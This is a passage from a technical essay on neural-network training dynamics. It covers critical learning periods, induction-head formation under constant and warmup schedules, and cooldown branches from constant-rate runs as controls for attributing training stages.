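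To test this, Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment at a constant learning rate of 0.001, chosen because it let the network converge without too much overfitting. Removing the blur late still reduced final accuracy, though the critical period lasted longer. A fully connected network trained on handwritten digits at a constant rate of 0.005 also had a critical period. They concluded that annealing, the gradual lowering of the learning rate, can't be the cause of critical periods.

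A longer critical period would be expected if accumulated learning rate sets the timing. The annealed run had accumulated between 1.17 and 1.40 by epochs 40 to 60, and a constant rate of 0.001 would need 1,170 to 1,400 epochs to reach the same total. Achille and colleagues describe the time scale only as longer. The control supports the presence of a critical period but provides much less evidence about its timing.

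### Recovery depends on the rate after the blur

The constant-rate run held the learning rate steady, but at a low value. The annealed schedule takes about 128 epochs to fall to 0.001, so in both experiments a network whose blur ended late had to recover with small steps. A constant rate of 0.05 would have been a stricter test.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested this possibility more directly by raising the rate again when the blur ended. He trained another standard image classifier, ResNet-18, with a rate that started at 0.1 and also fell by 3 percent per epoch, and reproduced the loss of accuracy. Resetting the rate to 0.1 removed most of that loss. In a related experiment, the deficit was early training on only 1,000 images, and the reset closed the accuracy gap completely.

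Restarting at a higher learning rate gave higher final accuracy. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs of blur was worse than leaving the schedule unchanged, which would have set the rate to 0.054 after 20 epochs and 0.030 after 40.

Pawlak's results don't contradict the constant-rate control. A critical period does not require a falling learning rate, but how much lasting damage it does depends heavily on the rate used afterwards. Achille and colleagues' claim that no amount of further training overcomes the deficit now looks true only of training at low rates.

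Their explanation for critical periods has been tested less than the effect. They measured the Fisher information, which estimates how strongly the network's output depends on its weights and also approximates the curvature of the loss. The Fisher information rose early in training and then fell, and the network was most sensitive to blur while it was high. But they did this analysis mainly on ResNets trained with a falling learning rate, and their constant-rate plot shows final accuracy, not Fisher information. The schedule could therefore partly cause the rise and fall, even if it doesn't cause the critical period.

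### Critical periods in linear networks

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, removed more of the possible causes at once. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with no nonlinear function between them, so it has no units that can switch off permanently. They trained at constant learning rates, 0.01 in one set of experiments and 0.2 in another, and computed each gradient from the full training set, which removed the noise from small batches.

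Kleinman and colleagues trained a network with two parallel pathways whose outputs are added together, a rough model of two eyes, and blocked learning in one pathway for 150 epochs. When the block began at the start of training, the other pathway learned every feature of the task and the blocked one never caught up. A block starting at epoch 400 affected only the features that neither pathway had learned yet, and one starting at epoch 750 had almost no effect. The combined output was correct each time, so this critical period affects only how the network divides the task between its pathways.

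In the other set of experiments, performance did suffer. The network had to fill in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 matrix after seeing 2,000 of them. The target matrix had rank 5, which means that five independent patterns are enough to build it. Long training on a rank-10 matrix beforehand made the network worse at the final task, even after 30,000 further epochs. The reason lies in how depth affects learning. In a network of D layers that starts from small weights, the strength σ of each pattern changes at a rate proportional to

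D · σ^(2 − 2/D) · (the pull of the gradient on that pattern).

With one layer the exponent is zero, so a pattern's current strength doesn't affect how fast it grows. With three layers the exponent is 4/3, so a pattern ten times stronger than another grows about 21 times faster under the same pull. A fresh network therefore builds a few strong patterns and leaves the rest near zero, which suits a rank-5 target. A network that has already built ten patterns can fit the visible entries without reducing them to five. The effect was absent with one layer and larger with three than with two. It disappeared with 4,000 visible entries, because they were enough to determine the target.

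These equations describe training in the limit of very small steps, where the learning rate only determines how fast training proceeds. Critical periods can therefore arise without a learning rate schedule. Kleinman and colleagues conclude that these periods depend mainly on the network's depth and the structure of the data. That holds for their linear models, but Pawlak's restarts show that the optimizer still strongly affects recovery in ordinary image classifiers.

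### The prefix-matching score and its chance level

A constant rate gave the opposite result for induction heads. Interpreting it requires a closer look at the marker, the prefix-matching score. To compute it, a researcher gives the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeats the sequence. Since the tokens are random, the only way to predict the second copy is to look back at the first. For a sequence of L tokens repeated once, the score of an attention head is

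PS = (1/L) Σ α(i, i − L + 1), summed over i from L + 1 to 2L,

where α(i, j) is the attention that the head pays from position i to position j. The current token last occurred at i − L, so the position i − L + 1 holds the token that followed it. In the sequence A B C A B, a perfect induction head at the second B puts all its attention on C and scores 1.

A head with no preference also scores above zero, by an amount that depends on the test. Qu and Liu, in *Emergence of Induction Head Depends on Learning Rate Schedule*, repeated a sequence of 10 tokens five times and put the chance level at about 0.1. A simple calculation gives about 0.08 for a head that spreads its attention evenly over all positions so far, if attention to any earlier match counts. This value approaches 0.1 as the repeats continue, because one position in ten is a match. Qu and Liu also took the highest score among all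 the heads in the model, which raises the chance level slightly.

The more usual test repeats 50 tokens once, and attention spread evenly then scores only about 0.014. A score of 0.1 would be no better than chance in Qu and Liu's test but seven times the chance level in the usual one. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, faced the same problem with very short contexts. They simulated random attention and found that a head needed a score of 0.72 to be clearly better than chance in a four-token context, but only 0.16 in a 16-token context. Without that correction, several of their models would have wrongly appeared to have induction heads.

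The prefix-matching score also measures only half of the mechanism, because a head can attend to the right token without copying it into the prediction. Aoyama and colleagues measured copying accuracy separately and found that it improved shortly after the prefix-matching score did.

### Fixed rates and a 100-step warmup

Qu and Liu trained a two-layer transformer on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The model had 12 attention heads per layer and, unlike Hoogland and colleagues' language model, feed-forward layers. They first tried three fixed learning rates and ran each to an accumulated rate of 3, so the runs with lower rates got more steps. None of the three models scored much above chance.

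They then increased the learning rate linearly over the first 100 steps and held it constant. Induction heads formed when the constant rate was 6 × 10⁻⁴. The table also includes the model of Hoogland and colleagues, which had no warmup either.

| Model | Plateau rate | Warmup | Steps | Accumulated rate | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and Liu | 0.00006 | none | 50,000 | 3 | no |
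| Qu and Liu | 0.0006 | none | 5,000 | 3 | no |
| Qu and Liu | 0.006 | none | 500 | 3 | no |
| Qu and Liu | 0.0006 | 100 steps | 5,000 | 2.97 | yes |
| Qu and Liu | 0.006 | 100 steps | 5,000 | 29.7 | no |
| Hoogland and colleagues | 0.001 | none | 17,000 | 17 | yes |

Induction heads didn't form at a plateau of 6 × 10⁻⁵, even with a warmup. Of the warmup lengths that Qu and Liu tried for the successful plateau, 100 steps produced the heads soonest. When the rate followed a cosine decay after the warmup, the heads still formed at a peak of 6 × 10⁻⁴ and still didn't at 6 × 10⁻³, so the final decay can't be what created them in this model.

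The most informative comparison is between the two runs at 6 × 10⁻⁴. They have the same rate for 4,900 of their 5,000 steps, and the warmup lowers the accumulated rate by only 0.03, or 1 percent, which can't explain why one model has induction heads and the other doesn't. Unless that difference is due to chance, something in the first 100 steps must have had effects that lasted for thousands of steps. Chance is a real possibility, because this is an exploratory blog post from January 2026 that reports no repeats with different random seeds. The post also doesn't state the batch size or context length.

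### Why the first hundred steps might matter

Qu and Liu suggest that an induction head is too delicate to form at a large learning rate. This could explain the failures at 6 × 10⁻³, but not why one of the two runs at 6 × 10⁻⁴ succeeded and the other failed, because the successful model almost certainly formed its induction heads after warmup ended, at the same learning rate as the model that failed.

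Large steps at the very start are a more likely explanation. Alimisis and colleagues show, for several simple architectures, that the curvature of the loss has a ceiling that falls with the loss itself:

curvature ≤ H₀ + H₁(L(w) − L*),

where L* is the lowest possible loss and H₀ and H₁ are constants. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature. Suppose H₀ is 10 and H₁ is 100 (invented values, for illustration). When the loss is 8 above its minimum, the curvature can reach 810 and the highest safe rate is about 0.0025. When the loss is 1 above its minimum, the highest safe rate is 0.018. A constant rate must then either be too high at the start or seven times lower than necessary later on. Alimisis and colleagues prove that, under this condition, gradient descent converges faster with a rising rate than with a fixed one.

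The proof doesn't cover Adam, and Qu and Liu adapted their training code from NanoGPT, whose script uses AdamW by default. There is a separate reason to use warmup with Adam. At the first step, the two running averages contain only one gradient, so the corrected ratio m̂/√v̂ is +1 or −1 for nearly every weight, and each of those weights moves by the full learning rate, however small or noisy its gradient was. Warmup makes these moves tiny.

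Neither argument explains the failure at 6 × 10⁻⁵. The successful run passed that rate at about its tenth step and took larger steps from then on, so the slow run is very unlikely to have failed because its early steps were too big. The slow run also had ten times as many steps and the same accumulated learning rate. At low rates, induction heads in this model seem to form more slowly than accumulated learning rate would predict, if they form at all.

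### Reconciling the blog post with a constant rate of 0.001

In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, previous-token heads developed from an accumulated learning rate of 6.5, and induction heads formed between 8.5 and 17. Qu and Liu stopped their fixed-rate runs at 3 and found no induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues' model reached 3 at step 3,000 and had no induction heads then either, so stopping it there would have given the same result.

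The two results are therefore compatible. Qu and Liu showed that a warmup makes induction heads form earlier in their setup. They did not show that a constant rate never produces them, although they claim in the heading for the fixed-rate runs that fixed rates fail. Continuing the run at a fixed 6 × 10⁻⁴ for about 28,000 steps would bring the accumulated rate to 17. This would take less than six times the compute of the original run and give strong evidence about whether the heads were late or absent.

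Aoyama and colleagues give a way to judge how long is long enough. They trained models with many combinations of batch size B (in sequences) and context length C (in tokens), added six public models, and fitted a formula for the step at which induction heads start to form:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62).

Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. With a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts that induction heads will form within 5,000 steps for any batch of four or more sequences. For them to form within 500 steps, the batch would need about 1,700 sequences. If Qu and Liu used a context of about that length, their fixed run at 6 × 10⁻³ was almost certainly too short to show anything. Their fixed run at 6 × 10⁻⁴ was long enough for induction heads to form in a normally scheduled model, which is consistent with the success of the version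 with a warmup.

The same formula predicts that induction heads should start to form between steps 1,400 and 1,700 in Hoogland and colleagues' model, which processed about 100,000 tokens per step. The exact step depends on how those tokens divide into sequences. The heads started to form at step 8,500, about five or six times later. The model's lack of warmup could be one reason. Every model that Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves had a warmup over the first 1 percent of steps, a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and a cosine decay, so their formula may hold only for similar schedules. But Hoogland and colleagues' model was also much smaller than any of those and had no feed-forward layers, and either difference could delay the heads.

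### When a marker disappears

Training at a constant learning rate removes warmup and decay, but it also changes the size of the first steps, the pace of learning and the amount of jitter at the end. If a structural marker still appears, that is good evidence that the schedule did not create the stage. The marker's disappearance would have at least three possible explanations.

A structure that hasn't appeared may only be late. This should be the default assumption for induction heads, because their timing varies widely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts their formation at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the models where researchers first described them, while Aoyama and colleagues cite earlier work that found them after as few as 64 million. A flat score is also weak evidence that nothing is happening. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), researchers traced which training examples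 contributed to an induction head. The examples were spread evenly over the whole run, although the head's score rose sharply within a short window. The head continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95 percent of the examples in that window. They interpret this as steady accumulation up to a threshold. A run that stops just below such a threshold looks the same as one that would never reach it, and the only way to distinguish them is to train for longer.

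Instability may instead have blocked the structure. Spikes in the loss, a loss that stalls well above that of the scheduled run, or a marker that returns when the researcher lowers the rate or adds a short warmup would suggest this. Qu and Liu's model at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻³ may be an example, because it failed even at an accumulated rate of 30, ten times what the successful model needed.

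The remaining possibility is that the stage is schedule-triggered and needs some feature of the original schedule, such as a decay. Supporting this would require showing that the marker stays absent at several stable constant learning rates, in runs that continue well past the expected point by both steps and accumulated learning rate, and that it returns when the original schedule is restored. None of the experiments on induction heads meets that standard. The warmup effect comes closest, but no run was long enough to rule out a delay.

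### Choosing the constant rate

Three natural choices for the constant rate are the schedule's peak, its mean over the whole run, and the value that gives the same accumulated rate at the stage in question. These choices test different things. For example, suppose a run of 100,000 steps warms up to 0.001 over 2,000 steps and then decays to zero along a cosine, and a new stage begins at step 30,000. The accumulated rate at that step is 27.2. The table lists the step at which the stage should begin in each constant-rate run if its timing depends only on the number of steps, or only on the accumulated rate.

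| Constant rate | How chosen | Start if steps set the timing | Start if accumulated rate sets the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | peak | 30,000 | 27,200 |
| 0.0005 | mean over the whole run | 30,000 | 54,400 |
| 0.00091 | matched at the stage | 30,000 | 30,000 |

The mean rate separates the two explanations best in this example. With the peak rate, their predictions are so close that ordinary variation between seeds could hide the difference. The matched rate can't separate them, but it can show whether the shape of the schedule matters. If the stage still moves or disappears in that run, neither the step count nor the accumulated rate can be the reason, so the cause must be the schedule's shape, such as its warmup.

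Training at a constant rate equal to the schedule's peak shows whether the network needs the decay, but it also has the highest risk of instability at the start. The choice of constant rate matters even more when the schedule peaks late. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, a constant rate equal to the schedule's rate when the LLC starts to fall would be 0.00035, less than an eighth of the peak.

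Results from a single constant learning rate can be misleading, as a study of grokking shows. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, and suddenly, starts to get new ones right. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained small transformers on six arithmetic operations at six learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², with three seeds for each combination. The networks grokked the same four operations at every rate and never grokked the other two, but the average time to grok ranged from about 136,000 steps at the lowest rate to about 200 at the highest.

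A researcher who tried only the lowest learning rate and stopped at 100,000 steps would probably have concluded that grokking needs a higher rate. Xu found that at rates of 0.003 and above, memorization and generalization overlap, with no clear plateau between them. A researcher who tried only these rates would have missed the separate stage before generalization, although the network learns to generalize in every case.

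Measuring training by accumulated learning rate instead of steps removes most of this variation. Calculated from Xu's averages, the accumulated rate is about 4.1 at the lowest learning rate, 2.7 at 10⁻³ and 2.0 at the highest. These values differ by a factor of two, while the step counts differ by a factor of nearly 700. The accumulated rates no longer agree when weight decay changes as well. In a second setup, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a tenth of the weight decay, the addition task took 570,000 steps, which is an accumulated rate of 28.5, compared with 2.9 in the original setup. At each step, AdamW shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, and these fractions add up to about 2.9 in both setups. This match may be partly luck, since the second setup had only two runs and a different number of layers, but it is a reason to keep weight decay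 fixed when matching accumulated rates.

A reasonable minimum is three constant rates that span about a factor of ten and include the matched value, with each rate run both from the first step and after a short warmup. Qu and Liu's two runs at 6 × 10⁻⁴ show why the warmup runs are worth the extra compute. If a marker appears only in the runs with warmup, the early steps are responsible, not the later schedule. Researchers should compare structural markers before comparing losses, since jitter alone raises the final loss at higher rates.

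## Cooldown branches from one constant-rate run

A constant-rate run doesn't show what learning-rate decay would have done. To find out, a researcher can start short runs, called cooldown branches, from its saved checkpoints and lower the learning rate in each to near zero over a few thousand steps. The original run, or parent, continues at the constant rate as the control. A branch and its parent are identical up to the checkpoint, so if they also see the same data afterwards, any difference between them comes from the cooldown.

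### Forking, cooling and keeping a control

After a short warmup, the parent run trains at a constant learning rate. At regular intervals, the researcher saves the weights, the optimizer state and the position in the data. Restarting a branch without the optimizer state would disturb training before the cooldown began, and without the data position the branch would train on different batches from the parent.

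From each checkpoint, a branch continues training while its learning rate falls to zero, usually linearly. The parent run continues on the same batches at the full rate. If the branch starts at step s and its cooldown lasts c steps, comparing it with the parent at step s + c isolates the effect of the cooldown. Comparing it with the parent at step s would also include the effect of c more steps of training.

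A linear decay to zero accumulates half as much learning rate as a constant schedule over the same steps. A branch that forks at step 20,000 and cools for 2,500 steps therefore ends with the accumulated rate that the parent had at step 21,250. If a marker appears in the parent at step 22,000, the branch may lack it at step 22,500 only because its weights have not moved far enough. Also measuring the parent at s + c/2, which is step 21,250 here, helps avoid mistaking this delay for an effect of low rates.

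The researcher then plots each structural marker against the fork step, with one curve for the uncooled parent run and another for the ends of the cooled branches. The forks might be 5,000 steps apart.

| Parent | Cooled branches | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss falls slowly; marker flat | Loss drops in every branch; marker unchanged | The drop is schedule-made |
| Marker appears at step 24,000 | Marker present only in forks from step 25,000 on | The parent changed and did not need the cooldown |
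| Marker never appears | Marker appears during cooling | The change is schedule-triggered |

Real results may combine these patterns. For example, a marker might never appear in the parent run but appear after cooldown in every fork from step 15,000 on. By that step, the parent must have acquired something that the earlier forks lacked. This could be the structure itself, hidden by fluctuations in the weights, or only a prerequisite for it, as previous-token heads are for induction heads.

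Some markers also respond directly to jitter. The bigram score that Hoogland and colleagues used is a cross-entropy, so random disturbance of the predictions makes it worse, and cooling should improve it at every fork. If every branch improves by a similar small amount, the cause is more likely to be noise removal than a new mechanism. A rise from chance level to a high score is harder to explain by noise removal. Averaging the parent's recent weights also removes much of the jitter without lowering the learning rate, which gives a second way to check whether an improvement is only noise removal.

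Branches also help with estimating the LLC, which jitter can bias. Each branch ends at a learning rate near zero, so its endpoint has little jitter. If a plateau in the parent run's LLC curve is missing from the curve drawn through the branch endpoints, jitter is a likely cause of the plateau.

### From scaling laws to LLM-jp-4

The method comes from research on training efficiency. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, named the warmup-stable-decay schedule and used it to measure how loss depends on the amount of training data. With a cosine schedule, each amount of data needs its own run, because the learning rate has to reach its minimum at the end. They instead branched from one constant-rate run at several points and lowered the learning rate in each branch.

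In a 36-million-parameter model, they forked the run at three points and tried cooldowns of different lengths. A cooldown lasting 10 percent of the total tokens was enough to get the best results, but 2.5 percent was not. So a missing marker after a very short cooldown is weak evidence, because the cooling may be incomplete.

Hägele and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, trained a 210-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate for 200,000 steps and branched off a cooldown every 20,000 steps. Of the decay shapes they tried, they preferred one that multiplies the peak rate by 1 − √x, where x is the fraction of the cooldown completed. The rate falls quickly at first, and its sum over the cooldown is a third of what a constant peak rate would give. In the 200,000-step run, a cooldown of 10,000 steps, or 5 percent, almost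 matched a full cosine schedule. The cooldown length needed seems to depend on the absolute number of steps as well as the fraction.

By October 2026 this had become a routine way to train large models. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara et al., 2026) describes a family of Japanese language models trained on about 12 trillion tokens. The first phase of the 8.6-billion-parameter dense model lasted 3,000,000 steps at a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Liu and colleagues created branches that ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, while the main run could continue unchanged. Each branch used the 1 − √x shape and lasted 100,000 steps, or about 210 billion tokens.

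Every branch had a cooldown of the same length, 100,000 steps. That is 10 percent of training for the first branch but only 3.3 percent for the last, and evaluation scores rose quickly after the decay began in all three. If the cooldown had lengthened with the run, later branches would have had both more constant-rate training and a longer cooldown, and either could have produced a marker that appeared only in late branches.

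All three projects aimed to produce finished models or scaling laws, and they evaluated their branches by loss and benchmark scores. Their results firmly establish that loss drops in cooldowns started at many points in the run. To identify a training stage, a researcher would also need to measure structural markers in the same design.

### The river-valley account

The usual explanation for the drop is geometric. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the loss surface as a steep valley with a river along its floor. The loss curves sharply across the valley and slopes gently downward along the river. A large learning rate makes the weights bounce between the hillsides, which raises the loss, but it also moves them quickly downstream. Lowering the rate lets them settle onto the river, so the loss falls to a level that depends on how far downstream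 they have moved.

Adding a river to the one-weight example from the first section makes this concrete. Lu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape*, give a simple case with one steep direction and one straight river. With a gentler slope, it becomes

L = x₁²/2 − 0.01x₂.

The river is the line x₁ = 0. The gradient along it is always −0.01, so each step moves x₂ forward by 0.01η and lowers the loss by 0.0001η. Noise of variance 1 in the x₁ direction adds the excess loss calculated earlier. The table compares two runs that start on the river at zero loss.

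| After 2,000 steps | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from progress along the river | −0.0200 | −0.0020 |
| Excess loss from jitter | +0.0263 | +0.0025 |
| Total | +0.0063 | +0.0005 |

The faster run has the higher loss, although it has moved ten times as far along the river. If its learning rate falls to 0.01, its total loss drops to about −0.0175 within about 230 steps, well below that of the slower run. Progress along the river depends only on accumulated learning rate, so nearly all of it came before the rate fell. A researcher who used the loss curve to judge when the learning happened would wrongly place much of it after the rate fell.

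The formal theory makes the strong assumptions that there is a single river, that it turns slowly, and that there is a clear gap between its curvature and that of every other direction. Lu and colleagues extend the theory to momentum under similar conditions. If a network reorganizes at a stage boundary, its flattest direction might change quickly there, so the theory may be least reliable at the points that matter most for attribution.

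Wen and colleagues also propose that the valley comes from differences in how predictable tokens are. Some tokens are nearly certain given the text before them, such as the end of a well-known name, while others could go many ways. In a toy model of word pairs, the near-certain tokens correspond to the river and the uncertain ones to the hillsides. The constant phase learns the near-certain tokens, and the decay improves predictions of the uncertain ones. In their account, the decay therefore does somewhat more than "uncover progress", because better probabilities for uncertain tokens are a change in what the model predicts. That change would still not require a new mechanism such as an induction head.

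### A drop from convex theory

Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, show that the drop doesn't even require a valley of this kind. They start from a known bound for SGD on convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate basins to move between. The bound limits how far the loss at the last step can lie above the loss at a reference point, such as the minimum:

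expected gap ≤ D²/(2γ Σηₜ) + γN.

Here γ is the base learning rate, ηₜ is the schedule as a fraction of that rate, and D is the distance from the starting weights to the reference point. The first term shrinks as accumulated learning rate grows. N depends on the size of the gradients and the shape of the schedule. At a constant rate, with gradients of size G, it is

N = (G²/2)(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1)),

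which grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps T. A cooldown removes this logarithmic growth.

The table shows the effect for D = G = 1 and a 400-step run that cools linearly over the last 80 steps, a setting from their simulations. It uses the γ that minimizes the bound for the cooled run, about 0.025.

| Point | Distance term | Gradient term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, step 320 | 0.061 | 0.093 | 0.155 |
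| Parent, step 400 | 0.049 | 0.096 | 0.145 |
| Branch, step 400 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.109 |

Over the same 80 steps, the bound falls by 0.046 in the branch and by 0.009 in the parent. The distance term is slightly smaller in the parent, which has accumulated more learning rate, so the branch's advantage comes entirely from the gradient term.

Schaipp and colleagues found that the shape of this bound closely matches the loss curves of a 210-million-parameter language model. They also computed lower bounds from worst-case functions, and these drop too. This matters because an upper bound can drop when the true loss does not. The sudden drop is clear only when the gradients do not shrink toward zero, which suggests that a network that fits all of its training data would show little or no drop.

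The theory covers SGD on convex problems, while the curves it matches come from training language models, which are not convex, with AdamW. Their agreement can't rule out structural change during a real cooldown, but it does show that a sharp drop should be expected even without stages. Linear regression supports this. Its best schedule can be calculated, and Naganuma and colleagues found that it ends in a sharp decay.

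### Measurements during the decay

Hu and colleagues measured how much the weights move in their 2.4-billion-parameter model. Before the decay, the weights change a lot from step to step while the loss hardly falls. During the decay, the weights change less and the loss falls faster. Jitter explains this well, because much of the earlier movement would cancel out.

They also recorded the gradient at every step in a smaller model. During the decay the gradient shrank, and successive gradients mostly pointed in similar directions. The similar directions could mean that the weights were making steady progress toward something new, or equally that they had stopped overshooting. In the one-weight example, a rate above 1/h carries the weight past the minimum, so the next gradient tends to point back, which doesn't happen at lower rates.

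The curvature that they report rose by about an order of magnitude, which might look like a change of phase. Their measure is

K = |D₂|/(1 + D₁²)^(3/2),

where D₁ and D₂ are the slope and second derivative of the loss along the path of the weights. D₁ fell exponentially, in step with the learning rate, and D₂ rose only slightly. If D₁ fell from 2 to 0 and D₂ stayed the same, K would still rise elevenfold. Much of the increase in K may therefore come from the vanishing slope, with little change in the shape of the surface.

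Interpolating between checkpoints provides other evidence. Hägele and colleagues mixed the weights from before and after a cooldown in varying proportions and found that the loss falls smoothly from the first to the second. Wen and colleagues saw the same between two checkpoints within the decay, but between two checkpoints in the constant phase the loss dipped in the middle, as it would between points on opposite sides of a valley. Cooling therefore seems to move the weights down into a valley they were already above. A new structure, such as an attention head, could still form during the cooldown, because the loss need not rise between a network without it and one with it.

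Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, compared cooldowns with different decay shapes. They trained a 210-million-parameter model for 26,400 steps, then ran each cooldown from that checkpoint for 6,600 more. Validation perplexity, which rises and falls with the loss, followed a pattern similar to the learning rate's.

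This suggests a further control for a doubtful marker, which is to cool the same fork with two schedules, one that lowers the learning rate early and one that lowers it late. A drop caused by the schedule should follow the learning rate in both runs. A structural change that happened to fall in the cooldown window should not follow it as closely, though a change triggered at a certain learning rate would also shift.

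Dremov and colleagues also repeated each cooldown with the same data in different orders. They split the final loss, relative to a better reference model, into two parts:

average loss − reference loss = (loss of averaged weights − reference loss) + (average loss − loss of averaged weights).

They call the first part bias and the second variance, and the best shapes balance the two. Shapes that keep the rate high for longer tend to have low bias and high variance, because the copies move further from where they began and end up further apart. Shapes that lower the rate early give more consistent results but leave the copies closer to where they began.

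Because cooldown results can vary with data order, running one branch per fork gives a stage control only a single sample at each fork. A marker near its threshold might appear under one data order and not another. A cooldown shape that allows more exploration also gives a new structure more opportunity to form.

They also analyzed the training data and found that, before cooldown, the model predicted recent batches better than older ones. Cooldown changed this pattern because the last batches arrive when the learning rate is almost zero and have little effect on the model. A marker computed on training text could therefore change because of when the model saw that text. Using held-out text or random sequences avoids this problem.

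### Evidence that decay enables new learning

The accounts so far treat the cooldown mainly as a way to remove noise, but older work gives it a larger role. In *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (2019), Kaichao You and colleagues trained a network at three successively lower learning rates and measured its accuracy on simple and complex patterns separately. The network learned the simple patterns quickly at the first rate. When the rate fell, overall accuracy jumped, mostly because of gains on the complex patterns. They also trained networks at each of the three rates without decay, and those with lower rates learned more of the complex patterns. They concluded that decay helps a network learn complex patterns.

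If that is right, the schedule triggers some of the changes at cooldown. The constant-rate runs support this conclusion, but noise removal could also explain them, because a network at a low constant rate has little jitter and complex patterns may be the ones that jitter obscures most. Measuring a marker for the mechanism behind the complex patterns just before the rate falls would distinguish the two explanations. Accuracy alone can't show whether the mechanism was already there but too noisy to work.

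Benchmark scores for language models are ambiguous in the same way. Hägele and colleagues trained a model with about a billion parameters, and some of its scores rose at the start of the cooldown while others did not. LLM-jp-4's scores rose sharply toward the end of its second phase, as the learning rate began to fall. Liu and colleagues single out GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math problems, and a benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks that the model answers step by step.

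A small reduction in noise can produce large gains on multi-step tasks. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each step right 95 percent of the time. It then solves 36 percent of the problems. If the cooldown raises per-step accuracy to 97 percent, the model solves 54 percent, even though it has only become slightly more reliable at a skill it already had.

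Uneven gains across benchmarks also do not establish whether the network learns something new during decay, because tasks differ in their sensitivity to noise. The accuracy results are therefore suggestive evidence of new learning, but the evidence for new mechanisms is weak.

### Raising the rate again

A branch also allows a reverse test. After the cooldown, the researcher raises the learning rate to its old value, continues training on the parent run's data, and checks which changes disappear.

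If the loss drop came from jitter alone, it should reverse quickly when the old rate is restored. In the one-weight example, returning to a rate of 0.1 reaches 99 percent of its effect in about 22 steps, compared with 230 for the cut, because the larger rate multiplies the remaining gap by 0.9² at each step. The loss should then return to the parent run's level at a similar accumulated learning rate. A short warmup back to the old rate makes temporary instability less likely.

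If a structural marker that appeared during cooling disappears when the rate is raised again, the structure needs a low rate to survive, or at least to be visible. If the marker remains while the uncooled parent still lacks it, the cooldown triggered a lasting change. The test could also show whether the collapse of normalization weights in Hoogland and colleagues' regression model is reversible. For that model, a researcher would first raise the rate to see whether the collapse begins, then lower it to see whether the collapse stops or reverses.

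In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Gupta, Thérien and Ibrahim (2023) started with 410-million-parameter models already trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. They raised the learning rate again, a step called re-warming, while training the models on a different dataset, SlimPajama. Loss first rose on both datasets, and performance on SlimPajama later improved.

Returning jitter could explain the rise on the Pile, but so could forgetting, since the model had stopped training on that data. A reverse test has to re-warm on the original data to exclude forgetting. Hägele and colleagues come closer to that condition, because their main comparison used a single dataset. They report that re-warming after a cosine schedule causes loss spikes from which training recovers slowly.

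Slow recovery doesn't fit a pure jitter account, in which the loss would return to the parent's level and stay on its path. Wen and colleagues suggest that the long decay of a cosine schedule does lasting damage to the model. They found no similar setback when they raised the rate after a short WSD cooldown, so they trained models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters by continuing from each cooled checkpoint at the high rate instead of returning to the fork. This gave a lower validation loss than ordinary branching for the same compute.

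Their result is a reason to use short cooldowns in a reverse test, since a long one may itself cause a change that won't reverse. It also indicates that cooldown steps contribute some lasting progress besides reducing noise, which is another reason to compare a branch with the parent run at a later step.

### What the branches cost

Suppose a researcher wants cooled models from eight forks, at 5,000, 10,000 and so on up to 40,000 steps, each with a cooldown of 2,500 steps. The parent takes 40,000 steps and the cooldowns take 8 × 2,500 = 20,000, so the total is 60,000. Eight separate runs of the same lengths would take

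(5,000 + 10,000 + … + 40,000) + 20,000 = 200,000 steps.

The parent also has to run for another 2,500 steps to serve as the control for the last fork, which raises the total to 62,500. Adding a reverse test of 2,500 steps to every branch brings the total to 85,000, including the extra steps for the parent. That is less than half the number of steps in the separate runs, which include no reverse test.

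Branching saves more computation as the number of forks grows. If the forks are evenly spaced, the computation needed for separate runs grows with the square of the number of forks, while the computation needed for branching grows in proportion to that number. Hägele and colleagues estimated that branching would have cut the computation for the earlier Chinchilla scaling experiments from 5.59 × 10²³ operations to 2.36 × 10²³.

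Repeats reduce the advantage, because cooling every fork under two more data orders adds 40,000 steps. Running the uncooled control on the same orders would add another 40,000. Storage also rises, because a full checkpoint with Adam's running averages holds about three times as many numbers as the weights alone.

Branches from the same parent run are not independent, because they share its initial weights, warmup and peak learning rate. If a structure forms by chance in the parent, it will appear in every branch taken after that point. A researcher with spare compute may learn more from a second parent with a different seed than from doubling the number of branches.

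### Changes in data and batch size at the cooldown

Developers often change the training data when the decay begins, because the model benefits most from good data at that point. This makes many published cooldowns unusable as schedule controls. Hu and colleagues showed that the effect can be large by cooling the same 2.4-billion-parameter model twice, once on its ordinary pretraining data and once with high-quality data and instruction-and-answer examples mixed in. They then gave both versions the same further training on four billion tokens of such examples.

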